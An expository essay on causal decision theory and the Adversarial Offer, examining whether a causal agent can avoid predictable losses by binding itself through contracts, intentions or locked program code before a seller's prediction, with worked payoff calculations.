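# Binding Oneself Before a Prediction: A Causal Decision Theorist's Escape from Adversarial Offers

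## What is an adversarial offer, and why does causal decision theory accept it?

Under causal decision theory, a rational agent chooses the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, judging outcomes by their probability given the act. An adversarial offer is a deal that a seller builds around a prediction of the buyer, on terms that a causal decision theorist will accept despite losing money on average. Critics treat such deals as evidence against causal decision theory. One reply is that a causal agent with enough warning would have bound itself to refuse before the seller made her prediction. The strength of that reply depends largely on how the offer works.

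### Two theories and the problem that separates them

In both evidential and causal decision theory, the agent weighs each act's possible outcomes by their probability and takes the act with the highest weighted average, its expected utility. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes that the evidential theorist maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility U among the cases where the agent does in fact perform act a, while the causal theorist maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a and left everything causally upstream of it unchanged.

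For most choices, the two numbers favor the same act. Studying for an exam, for example, makes a pass more likely on either calculation. The numbers can favor different acts when an act is a symptom of something it does not cause. Sjölander's running example is a genetic lesion that inclines people to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. In many versions, smoking itself does no harm. Smokers still get cancer more often, so learning that one is about to smoke is bad news, and a simple evidential calculation counts against smoking. The causal calculation does not, because abstaining won't remove the lesion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the causal motto as aiming "for the good and not just signs of the good", and describes the causal view as the prevailing one among theorists who draw the distinction.

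Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, made the disagreement famous. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that the agent would take that box alone.

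| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever way people choose. The evidential theorist reasons that taking one box yields $1,000,000 with probability 0.9, which is worth $900,000. Taking both yields $1,000 with probability 0.9 and $1,001,000 with probability 0.1, which is worth $101,000, so the evidential theorist takes one box. The causal theorist compares the options within each column of the table, because the money is already in place. If the probability that the million is there is x, one box is worth $1,000,000x and two boxes are worth $1,000,000x + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever x is. Philosophers call an option dominant if it does better in every column.

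Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus, and sides with the causal theory. Neal also notes that the predictor need not be especially accurate. With these prizes, the two theories disagree once its accuracy passes 50.05%, and Neal argues that an ordinary examiner could achieve moderate accuracy with present-day technology, using statistical patterns in people's histories and measurements.

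### The offer itself

Newcomb's problem has a weakness as an argument against causal decision theory, because the causal theorist gains less than the evidential theorist but still gains $1,000. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) present a similar case, called Adversarial Offer, in which the causal theorist pays to be worse off.

A seller puts two closed boxes, B1 and B2, on the table. Each costs $1, and the buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do, and she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. So if she expected him to buy B1, B1 is empty and B2 holds $3. If she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes hold $3. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer knows all the rules. He is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about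 the average amount of money. He has no coin or other randomising device whose outcome the seller cannot predict.

These are the buyer's gains and losses, after the price of the box:

| | Seller expected B1 | Seller expected B2 | Seller expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An evidential theorist reasons that if the buyer purchases B1, the seller has probably foreseen it, in which case B1 is empty. B1 holds $3 only if she predicted wrongly, which has probability 0.25, so the purchase is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. The same calculation applies to B2. Buying nothing is worth $0, so the evidential theorist declines.

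The causal theorist does not use that 0.25, because it is a probability given the purchase, and buying a box cannot change what is already in it. He instead considers how likely each box is to hold money before he takes his own choice into account. Let r₁ be his probability that the seller expected him to buy B1, r₂ the same for B2, and r₀ his probability that she expected no purchase. These three cover every possibility, so r₀ + r₁ + r₂ = 1.

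B1 holds money if the seller expected the buyer to take B2 or nothing, which the buyer believes has probability r₀ + r₂. Similarly, B2 holds money with probability r₀ + r₁. These probabilities sum to 2r₀ + r₁ + r₂ = 1 + r₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them must be one half or more. Whatever the buyer believes about the seller, he therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying the box more likely to hold the $3. Declining is worth zero, so he buys.

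For example, a buyer who thinks the seller most likely expected him to pick B1 might set r₁ = 0.6, r₂ = 0.3 and r₀ = 0.1. Then B1 holds money with probability 0.4 and B2 with probability 0.7. The causal values are $0.20 for B1 and $1.10 for B2, so he picks B2. But if the seller is as good at predicting him as they both believe, she has probably followed the same reasoning and left B2 empty.

The argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem relies on dominance, but no row in the offer's table dominates. Each purchase loses a dollar in one column, where declining does better. The buyer decides by averaging over the columns, using weights that ignore the evidence his own choice would give him about the seller's prediction. A theorist could therefore keep the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem and still look for another way to handle the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a few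 revisions of the causal theory along those lines.

### How accurate the seller has to be

The numbers $1, $3 and 0.75 are convenient rather than essential. Let each box cost p, let the prize be m, and let q be the seller's accuracy. The causal buyer is sure to find one box with an expected value of at least m/2 − p, so he is certain to buy if m is more than 2p. The seller collects p on each sale and pays out m whenever she predicted wrongly, so she profits on average if (1 − q)m is less than p. Putting the two conditions together, the scheme works whenever

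2p < m < p / (1 − q).

With p = 1 and m = 3, the right-hand condition requires q to exceed two thirds, so a seller with 75% accuracy satisfies it. At that accuracy, any prize between $2 and $4 works, and her average profit per sale rises toward $0.50 as the prize falls toward $2.

A much less accurate seller can also run the scheme by offering a smaller prize. A suitable prize exists whenever the accuracy q is above one half. At 55% accuracy, it must lie between $2 and about $2.22. If the prize is $2.10, the causal buyer expects a net gain of at least $0.05 from the box he thinks is more likely to be filled, so he buys it, and the seller makes about $0.055 on average. A seller who fills one of the two boxes at random will correctly predict the choice of a buyer who is sure to take one half the time, so Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a causal agent would have to be completely unpredictable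 to be safe.

People are somewhat predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to rock-paper-scissors, which has much the same structure, since each player wants to do what the other did not foresee. One online program that predicts its human opponents had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. They also consider a buyer that is a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller has read. She could predict that buyer perfectly, so it would lose $1 on every box it bought, instead of losing money only on average.

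The assumption of risk-neutrality matters more than it may seem to. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that in a closely related family of cases the causal theory recommends the risky option only to a risk-neutral agent, and that a risk-averse causal theorist can choose the safe one. Applied to the offer, that would let a cautious buyer decline. But this is a partial escape at best, because a seller with 75% accuracy can raise the prize to just under $4 and still expect a profit. The buyer then sees at least an even chance of gaining almost $3 from his favourite box, against a possible loss of $1. Anyone only mildly averse to risk will accept that.

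### Why a voluntary loss is worse than a missed fortune

Causal theorists' standard answer to the complaint that they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrationality. The agent who takes both boxes finds the opaque one empty, but nothing he could have done by then would have filled it, and taking only the opaque box would have left him with $1,000 less. It is also unfair to test a theory by whether its followers always end up richest, as Oesterheld and Conitzer concede, because for any theory one can imagine a benefactor who gives people money simply for following a different one.

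That answer is less convincing for the adversarial offer, because the buyer can decline, which pays zero in every column of the table. The agent who declines gets no reward for it either. If the seller foresaw the refusal, both boxes contain $3, and a causal theorist can fairly say that the agent passed up an easy $2. Still, the agent who declines loses no money, while the causal buyer loses money on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this as a voluntary loss, because the buyer could have walked away without losing anything.

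They also give a practical reason for taking the adversarial offer more seriously than Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's predictor gives money away, and few people are likely to meet such a benefactor. Someone who believes that taking one box is right could therefore stay with the causal theory on the grounds that the error will never cost him anything. But a seller who can predict causal theorists makes money from them with the adversarial offer, so she has a motive to look for them. She couldn't profit from Newcomb's problem by charging admission, because a causal theorist who foresees that he will take both boxes and find the opaque one empty will not pay more than $1,000 to play.

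Causal and evidential decision theorists would agree that causal buyers lose money on average, even though, as Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge, they disagree partly about what "expectation" means. The figure of −$0.25 comes from a probability conditional on the purchase, which causal theorists decline to use when choosing. But suppose a thousand causal buyers each pay $1 for a box, and the seller is as accurate as advertised. She collects $1,000. About 750 buyers find an empty box and about 250 find $3, so she pays out roughly $750 and keeps $250.

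More awkwardly for the causal theorist, the buyer himself agrees with the seller's valuation after the purchase. Once he has paid $1 for B2, he treats his choice as evidence and concludes that the seller probably predicted it, so his box is empty with probability 0.75. The box is now worth $0.75 to him. The contents of the boxes have not changed, and he has learned only which box he bought. He could have worked this out beforehand, since he knew the seller's accuracy and could foresee that he would regret whichever box he bought.

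Decision theorists call this pattern decision instability, and they discussed it before the adversarial offer was proposed. In Death in Damascus, a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory, a man can be in Damascus or Aleppo at midnight. Death, who predicts people well, will be waiting in the city where he expects to find the man, so deciding on either city gives the man reason to prefer the other. The man has no safe third option, whereas the buyer does, although according to orthodox causal decision theory, he should reject it.

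Other critics have built similar cases. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a choice of bets in which the causal theory prefers one that is certain to lose to one that is certain to win. In Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory*, an agent may take either an envelope with $40 in it or one of two boxes that together hold $100. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she expected the agent to take one of the boxes, she put all the money in the other, and if she expected the agent to take the envelope, she put $50 in each. The calculation is nearly the same as the one above. The causal values of the two boxes must add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and the causal agent leaves the envelope and very probably gets nothing. This agent only misses a gain, however, while the buyer in the adversarial offer loses money.

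### What causal theorists say in reply

Some causal theorists say the buyer should pick his box by a coin toss that the seller cannot foresee, which would earn him at least $0.50 on average. Others add the requirement that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent supposes he has made it, and neither box is ratifiable. Wolfgang Schwarz combines the two ideas in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He accepts the causal theory, sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right, and holds that the buyer should stay undecided as long as the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end.

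These replies work only if the buyer can be somewhat unpredictable, and the terms of the offer rule that out. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that orthodox causal decision theory always rates at least one of the boxes as highly as tossing the coin, and that a seller who can detect coin-tossing could take the money out when she sees it. Declining is also not ratifiable, because a buyer who supposes that he will decline must think that both boxes are probably full, and then he would rather buy one.

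The reply considered here keeps causal decision theory as it is but has the agent bind himself before the prediction. To bind oneself is to do something now that makes a later course of action irrevocable. Schwarz describes it as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. He says it is uncontroversial that an agent in Newcomb's problem who can bind himself to taking one box before the prediction should do so. Causal theorists can agree, because the predictor has not yet examined the agent, so binding would help cause the million to be in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a weaker form of the idea, in which a rational person prepares for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is still irrational in the circumstances in which the person does it.

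The same defence applies to the offer if the buyer learns of it before the seller has gathered any information about him. The buyer can foresee that he will buy a box if nothing prevents him. He can also foresee that the box will probably be empty, because at this stage he predicts his later purchase as the seller would. Making the purchase impossible would save him an expected $0.25, so causal decision theory recommends doing so, and paying something for it if necessary. A causal agent who has notice and can bind himself therefore does not lose money to the seller on average, beyond the cost of binding. The losses fall on agents who had no warning or no way to bind themselves, and the defender attributes those losses to their circumstances rather than to the theory's advice.

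Under orthodox causal decision theory, a buyer who did not bind himself before the prediction should still spend a dollar on a box. Critics will ask why he should not simply refuse, since he would have paid beforehand to be bound to refuse.

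## What would a causal agent pay to bind itself before the prediction?

How much the buyer would pay to be bound depends on when he hears about the offer. Suppose he hears on Saturday. The seller will study him and make her prediction on Sunday, then offer him the two boxes on Tuesday. She collects no information about him before Sunday, so anything he does to himself on Saturday can still affect her prediction.

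### The price on Saturday

On Saturday, the buyer cannot yet buy a box, so he treats his later decision like any other random variable in his environment. Oesterheld and Conitzer make this point about causal agents in a longer version of their case. He therefore values staying free at −$0.25, the evidential theorist's figure for a purchase, even though he will refuse to use that figure on Tuesday.

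He can accept it on Saturday because he is then choosing only whether to bind himself, and he judges that act by its effects. Being bound to decline is worth $0, whereas he expects to lose $0.25 if he stays unbound, so he will pay up to $0.25 to be bound. Binding himself to buy B1 would not help, because the seller would foresee that purchase as reliably as any other.

Against a perfect predictor he would lose the whole dollar, so he will pay up to $1. In general, if a box costs p, the prize is m and the seller's accuracy is q, the most he will pay is

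p − (1 − q)m.

This is also the seller's average profit on a sale, because every dollar he loses goes to her. With a $1 box and a $3 prize, the stated assumptions give these prices:

| Seller's accuracy | Expected result if the buyer stays free | Most he would pay to be bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +$0.20 | nothing |
| 70% | −$0.10 | $0.10 |
| 75% | −$0.25 | $0.25 |
| 90% | −$0.70 | $0.70 |
| 100% | −$1.00 | $1.00 |

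The table assumes that he is certain the offer is coming. If he thinks there is one chance in ten, the most he would pay to bind himself falls from $0.25 to 2.5 cents. If he expects the seller to come back every week for a year, and one act of binding would cover all her visits, it rises to $13. Binding is worth less to him if it also rules out good purchases. For example, if he could only ban himself from buying sealed boxes of any kind, and would therefore miss an honest bargain worth $0.10, he would pay at most $0.15.

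The sums are far larger in Newcomb's problem. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, an agent who will take both boxes expects $101,000, while one who bound himself before the prediction to take only the opaque box expects $900,000. He should therefore be willing to pay up to $799,000 to be bound. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, work through a version with a very reliable predictor, in which the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost him $2,000 if he takes both boxes. Their causal agent signs, but only if the contract is offered before the prediction. Their evidential agents refuse because they know they will take one box anyway.

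The $2,000 fine can be tiny compared with the million because it only has to exceed the $1,000 that the agent would gain by also taking the transparent box. Once he has signed, taking both boxes leaves him $1,000 worse off than taking one, whatever the predictor did, so under causal decision theory he should take one.

### How large a fine has to be

A buyer facing the adversarial offer could sign a similar contract on Saturday, promising to pay a fine if he buys either box. The fine has to exceed what a box will seem to be worth on Tuesday, which is more than one might expect because successful binding makes the boxes more attractive.

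The seller fills both boxes only when she expects a refusal. Suppose the binding has worked so far and the buyer expects to decline. The seller has foreseen this with probability 0.75. Suppose also that her mistakes are split evenly, with a 0.125 probability that she expected him to buy B1 and the same for B2. Then each box holds money with probability 0.875, and he values buying either one at 0.875 × $3 − $1 = $1.625. On the same assumptions about her mistakes, an unbound buyer who thinks he is equally likely to pick either box values buying either one at only about $0.69.

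If r₀ is the buyer's probability that the seller expected him to refuse, the average causal value of the two boxes is $0.50 + $1.50r₀. It rises from $0.50, when he is sure she expected him to buy, to $2, when he is sure she expected him to refuse. So the better she is at foreseeing his refusal, the more he stands to gain, by causal reasoning, from buying a box after all.

A fine of more than $2 is enough under any beliefs about the boxes, because even a box that is certain to be full yields only $2 after its price. With a fine of $2.50, the buyer's gains and losses become:

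| | Seller expected B1 | Seller expected B2 | Seller expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$3.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Buy B2 | −$0.50 | −$3.50 | −$0.50 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Declining now dominates, which it did not do in the original offer. The buyer declines and never pays the fine, so the contract costs him only what he paid to sign it.

A smaller fine might be worse than none. With a fine of $1, a buyer who expected to decline would still expect to gain $0.625 by buying either box, so he would buy one. If the seller foresaw his purchase with her usual accuracy, he would lose $1.25 on average, instead of $0.25 without the fine.

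In general, the fine must exceed m − p, the profit on a full box. A seller who offers a bigger prize therefore makes binding both harder to achieve and less worthwhile. If a seller with 75% accuracy offers $3.90, the fine has to be above $2.90, but the buyer will pay only 2.5 cents to be bound.

Another problem with contracts is that the buyer could pay his way out. On Tuesday he would pay a dollar to be released. The person entitled to the fine would gain by accepting, since that person gets nothing if the buyer keeps to the contract. If the buyer can foresee this on Saturday, the contract is not worth signing. He needs a counterparty who can't release him, or who would refuse the money out of dislike for him.

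### An extra option or a stronger will

The buyer can sign the contract, but it is less clear whether firmly making up one's mind should also count as binding. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two things people might mean when they say that an agent can bind himself.

Besides his ordinary acts, the buyer might have a binding act for each course of action he could pursue. Performing it leads to the same outcome as pursuing that course would have. Meacham pictures the agent's future as a branching tree of choices, in which a binding act lets him skip to the end of any branch. A binding act can also be partial, settling only what he will do in one kind of situation. For example, the buyer could bind himself only to refuse this seller's boxes.

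Alternatively, he might be an agent with exceptional willpower. He has no extra options, but whatever he plans to do, he does.

Meacham argues that willpower gives no advantage to an agent who continues to follow decision theory. Suppose the buyer has all the willpower he could want and plans on Saturday to decline. On Tuesday he can still buy a box, and causal decision theory still ranks buying above declining. If he follows the theory, he buys and is no better off than a weak-willed buyer. If he sticks to the plan, he acts against the theory, so he is no longer a causal decision theorist in the relevant sense. He may well be better off, but not as a result of following causal decision theory.

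An extra option avoids this problem. The buyer decides on Saturday, based on the decision's effects, and has nothing left to decide on Tuesday. The contract with a fine differs slightly, because he can still buy a box. But he doesn't need willpower to decline, since the fine makes declining what the causal theory recommends.

The distinction is not clear-cut. Meacham acknowledges that an iron-willed agent's resolution could be described as an act that leads straight to the planned outcome, which would make willpower an extra option. Whether that description fits the buyer depends on whether resolving to decline would, by itself, remove Tuesday's choice. If it would, binding would be free, and he would have no reason to pay for contracts.

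### Can an intention bind?

The best-known reason to doubt that binding oneself could be free comes from *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983). A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. The money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you can keep it even if you change your mind and don't drink.

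Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You can see this tonight. If you plan to take the money and not drink, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner won't find that intention.

Kavka considers ways to bind yourself to drinking the toxin. You might promise someone who would never release you that you will drink it, sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Any of these would give you a good reason to drink, so you could form the intention and become rich. The billionaire's contract rules them out, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Kavka thinks that without them you would find it impossible or extremely difficult to form the intention. He concludes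 that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself, so we can't intend something just because intending it would be profitable, any more than we can believe something for that reason.

The buyer's bare intention to decline faces the same obstacle. On Saturday he has a reason to want that intention, since declining would save him $0.25. But he can foresee that on Tuesday causal reasoning will give him a reason to buy that is worth as much as $2. If Kavka is right, a buyer who sees this clearly cannot sincerely intend to decline. He needs something like the hitman, although a $2.50 fine would be enough.

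Kavka's billionaire pays for the intention to drink, so the best outcome is to form that intention and then not drink. The seller in the adversarial offer instead predicts what the buyer will do, and by stipulation she is right three times in four, whether or not he changes his mind. An intention he later abandons would therefore gain him nothing on average.

The two cases also differ in regret. Someone who takes the million and pours away the toxin has nothing to regret, whereas the buyer will believe, as soon as he has paid, that his box is probably empty. Anticipating that regret might help an ordinary person stick to a plan of declining, but an orthodox causal theorist knows he will regret the purchase and makes it anyway.

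The buyer's problem differs from a dieter's. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, contrasts toxin cases with ordinary temptation, in which a person expects his preferences to shift temporarily as the time to act approaches. A dieter's resolution protects what he usually wants from a brief desire for cake. The buyer has no such desire to resist. On both Saturday and Tuesday, he wants as much money as possible, and the only change in between is that the seller has made her prediction.

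Philosophers still disagree about which constraints on intention the toxin puzzle reveals, according to Rudy-Hiller's *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* (2019). *On the Rationalist*, another discussion of the puzzle, says a solution must show that one can form the intention, that one can drink the toxin, or that one has a good enough reason to drink it. The dispute in the buyer's case is about whether he has a good enough reason to decline, since nobody doubts that he is physically able to.

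David Gauthier thought that such an agent could have one. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff 2022) quotes him as holding that it can be rational to commit oneself to an act and afterwards consider only what is compatible with it, provided one expects to do better than without the commitment. A buyer who plans to decline and then declines passes this test, because he ends up with $0 instead of an expected loss of $0.25. The toxin drinker also passes, because he gets a million dollars in exchange for a day of illness. But Gauthier is proposing a different standard for what to do on Tuesday. A causal theorist who accepts it has changed his theory, so he can't use it to show that orthodox causal decision theory lets agents bind themselves for free by forming intentions.

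### Does the predictor have to notice?

Writers on Newcomb's problem usually want a commitment both to get the agent the million and to bind him. GreaterWrong's *Pre-Commitment*, a reference entry on an online discussion site, treats these separately. A commitment gets the agent the million if the predictor can read it, and it binds him if he follows through. The entry also distinguishes formal commitment, such as paying a deposit or rewriting one's source code, from "effective" commitment, which is just the fact that in a deterministic universe one was always going to do what one does. On that view, formal commitment differs only in being easier to predict.

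In Newcomb's problem, an agent who binds himself to take only the opaque box ends up worse off if the predictor doesn't notice. If she still expects him to take both boxes, she leaves the opaque box empty, and he gets nothing instead of $1,000. But she doesn't have to notice very reliably. With these prizes, and ignoring its cost, binding is worthwhile if it raises the probability that she expects him to take one box by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

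The adversarial offer requires less of the buyer. His binding has to hold, but he doesn't have to convince anyone of it. Declining pays $0 in every column of the table, so he saves his $0.25 even if the seller never finds out that he is bound. If she does find out, the main difference is that she has no reason to make him the offer.

Game theorists have studied how much a commitment is worth when others see it imperfectly. The standard model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses after seeing it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that this model assumes the second player always observes the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of committing first. A second player who is already sure what the first will do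 dismisses any surprising signal as an error, so the first player gains nothing by committing to something else.

That would be a problem for anyone hoping to influence a predictor by binding himself. But *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's result depends on considering only equilibria in which nobody randomises. If players may randomise and the noise is small, the game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players.

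The result does not apply directly to Newcomb's problem as philosophers usually state it. There, the predictor's accuracy is given in advance and holds whichever way the agent chooses, so the predictor can't decide to ignore what she sees. A real buyer may be closer to the "translucent" players that *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* describes, who settle on a strategy and can then depart from it, but with some chance that the other player will see them do so.

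### People, contracts and programs

Oesterheld and Conitzer think it realistic to assume that the buyer can't bind himself at will, because humans can't commit themselves to arbitrary courses of action. Some people come close, such as those Kavka mentions as an oddity, who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. For someone like that, breaking the promise might hurt more than $2 would please him, so the promise would work as a fine. But the buyer Oesterheld and Conitzer describe cares only about money, so he has no pride to put at stake.

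A contract can hold people to a choice when they lack the resolve to stick to it themselves. A predictor can also check a contract more easily than a state of mind, provided she knows it exists. But contracts depend on other people to enforce them and to refuse if the buyer offers to pay for his release. Drawing one up is also likely to cost more than $0.25, so it would make sense only if the stakes were larger or the seller kept coming back.

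A computer program could be in a much better position. Its owner could add a rule on Saturday that makes it decline such offers, and lock the code so that nothing can change the rule before Tuesday. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, observes that a deterministic decision procedure always gives the same output for the same input. A seller with a copy of the program could therefore run it on the offer to check for the new rule.

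Researchers have studied agents of this kind in program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing a move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one such program, CliqueBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. An opponent can verify this commitment by reading CliqueBot's code. The paper also discusses programs that simulate their opponents, which can work even when the opponent's code is hard to interpret.

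Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They gave the models 239 programs written to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models did significantly worse on programs that made random choices, which fits the causal theorist's other defence, tossing a coin whose outcome the seller can't foresee.

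These figures are averages over a yes-or-no question, so they don't show that a model could predict a particular buyer's choice of box with 88% accuracy. If a seller could predict that accurately, the price formula implies that a buyer facing the usual $3 prize would pay up to $0.64 to be bound.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast readable code, which people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify, with the opaque weights of a neural network. An AI system that chooses directly from such weights may therefore have trouble proving that it is bound, much as a person would. It could avoid this problem by submitting a short program to deal with the seller on its behalf.

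Programs the seller can read therefore have the most to gain from binding. Their owners should be willing to pay up to $1, the price against a perfect predictor, for a change that may take a minute to write. But the change can influence the prediction only if the seller reads the version that will run on Tuesday. If she copied the code on Friday, an edit on Saturday won't affect what she puts in the boxes.

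## What if the prediction has already been made?

Everitt and colleagues describe a contract that costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 fine for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent will sign it only if the prediction has not yet been made.

In the paper's example, the predictor is right 99% of the time. Signing early makes her expect the agent to take one box, so an agent that signs and then takes one box gets the million minus the fee, or $700,000. The agent signs because it expects only $501,000 from refusing and taking both boxes. That figure is lower because, in the model, the agent starts out thinking the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty.

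Suppose the agent is offered the same contract after the prediction. Whatever the opaque box holds, signing costs $300,000 and gives the agent a reason to leave behind the $1,000 in the other box, so it ends up $301,000 poorer than if it had refused. It would refuse the contract even if signing were free. A late chance to bind itself is useless to a causal agent in Newcomb's problem, and can do the agent real harm in the adversarial offer.

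### Binding on Monday

Suppose the seller studied the buyer and filled the two boxes on Sunday. The buyer first hears about them on Monday, and on Tuesday he will be able to buy one for $1. In the meantime, someone offers to bind him to any course of action he likes.

The buyer still values binding himself to decline at $0, as he did on Saturday. Binding himself to buy a box looks much better to him than it did on Saturday, when the seller would have foreseen it. By Monday the money is already in place, so the buyer reasons about Monday's contract just as an unbound buyer reasons about Tuesday's purchase, and he values binding himself to buy the box more likely to hold money at $0.50 or more.

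Leaving the choice open is still worth −$0.25, because he forecasts Tuesday's purchase just as he did on Saturday.

| What the buyer does on Monday | What he thinks it is worth | What it earns on average |
|---|---|---|
| Binds himself to buy the likelier box | $0.50 or more | −$0.25 |
| Binds himself to decline | $0 | $0 |
| Stays free, and buys a box on Tuesday | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |

He will therefore pay at least $0.75 to be bound to a purchase instead of staying free. If the seller predicts purchases that buyers bind themselves to as accurately as any others, his box is empty three times in four, and he loses the same $0.25 on average that he would have lost by doing nothing on Monday. If he paid $0.75 for the contract, his average loss is $1.

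In general, with a prize of m and a seller of accuracy q, he will pay at least

(q − ½)m.

The price of the box doesn't affect how much the causal decision theorist would pay to be bound, because he expects to buy the box either way. Against a perfect predictor offering $3, he would pay at least $1.50 to be bound to a purchase that is certain to lose him another $1.

Oddly, he values the same box, at the same price, at least $0.75 more if he settles the purchase on Monday than if he leaves it until Tuesday. This is because, on Monday, he ignores the evidence Monday's act would give him about the seller's prediction but takes full account of the evidence Tuesday's act would give him.

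This assumes that the seller's accuracy holds up when buyers bind themselves, which it might not. If she studied the buyer on Sunday without knowing that he would get a chance to bind himself, he might choose his box in a way she didn't anticipate. If her accuracy about these purchases falls below two thirds, buyers make money on average. But a buyer can't count on surprising her, especially if she sells the contracts herself.

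The buyer may also not know whether the seller has already studied him. If she hasn't, binding himself to buy a box will lose him $0.25 on average. If she has, he values binding himself to buy at $0.50 or more. He therefore prefers it to binding himself to decline if he thinks the chance that she has studied him is more than one in three. The defence works only if he is at least two thirds sure that she hasn't.

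A causal theorist might object that the buyer should not treat Tuesday's purchase as evidence, even on Monday. The agent in Everitt and colleagues' model values a plan as though none of its acts, including later ones, were evidence about the prediction. It therefore valued refusing the contract at $501,000, although an agent that takes both boxes against a 99% accurate predictor can expect only $11,000. A buyer who reasoned like this on Monday would value staying free at $0.50 or more, the same as binding himself to buy, so he would not pay for the contract.

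But he would think the same on Saturday. Staying free would look better to him than being bound to decline, so he would not pay for early binding either. The defence relies on a buyer who can foresee on Saturday that he will lose money on Tuesday. Such a buyer can also foresee the loss on Monday, and that foresight leads him to pay for the wrong contract.

### When the evidence is older than the chance to bind

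The time an agent has to bind itself depends on when the predictor gathers its evidence. Neal mentions the philosopher Peter Slezak's suggestion that a predictor could detect a decision in the brain's electrical activity 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person becomes aware of it. An agent facing that predictor could bind itself until almost the last moment. Neal dismisses the idea as ridiculous, and has the predictor rely on an examination and perhaps on facts such as the person's age, place of birth and grades in past courses. The person has no choice about place of birth, and has usually earned the grades long before hearing about the boxes.

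Meacham gives an extreme case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. Even an agent that can bind itself perfectly can't cause the million to be in the box, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Meacham argues that causal decision theorists therefore still face the old complaint that they end up poor, even if we consider only agents who can bind themselves.

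A critic might make the same complaint about an evidential agent. Meacham considers one whose first beliefs include what is in the boxes. This agent was never ignorant of the contents, so it had no chance to bind itself beforehand. It takes both boxes and ends up as poor as the causal agent. Meacham replies that the complaint has force only against agents who expect beforehand to do better by one choice and then make the other. The evidential agent in this case has always believed that taking one box would get it nothing. A causal agent facing an ordinary Newcomb predictor expects people who take one box to get rich, but takes two. The buyer in the adversarial offer is much like this causal agent, since he can foresee that buying will lose him money and buys anyway.

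Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a similar case in which the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. They consider what is best "ex ante", meaning from the standpoint of an agent that has not yet met the problem. For a causal agent, the answer depends on how early that standpoint is. At any time after its birth, committing to one box would not affect the prediction, so it should still plan to take both. Causal decision theory would favour one box only if the agent could somehow choose its genes before its own birth.

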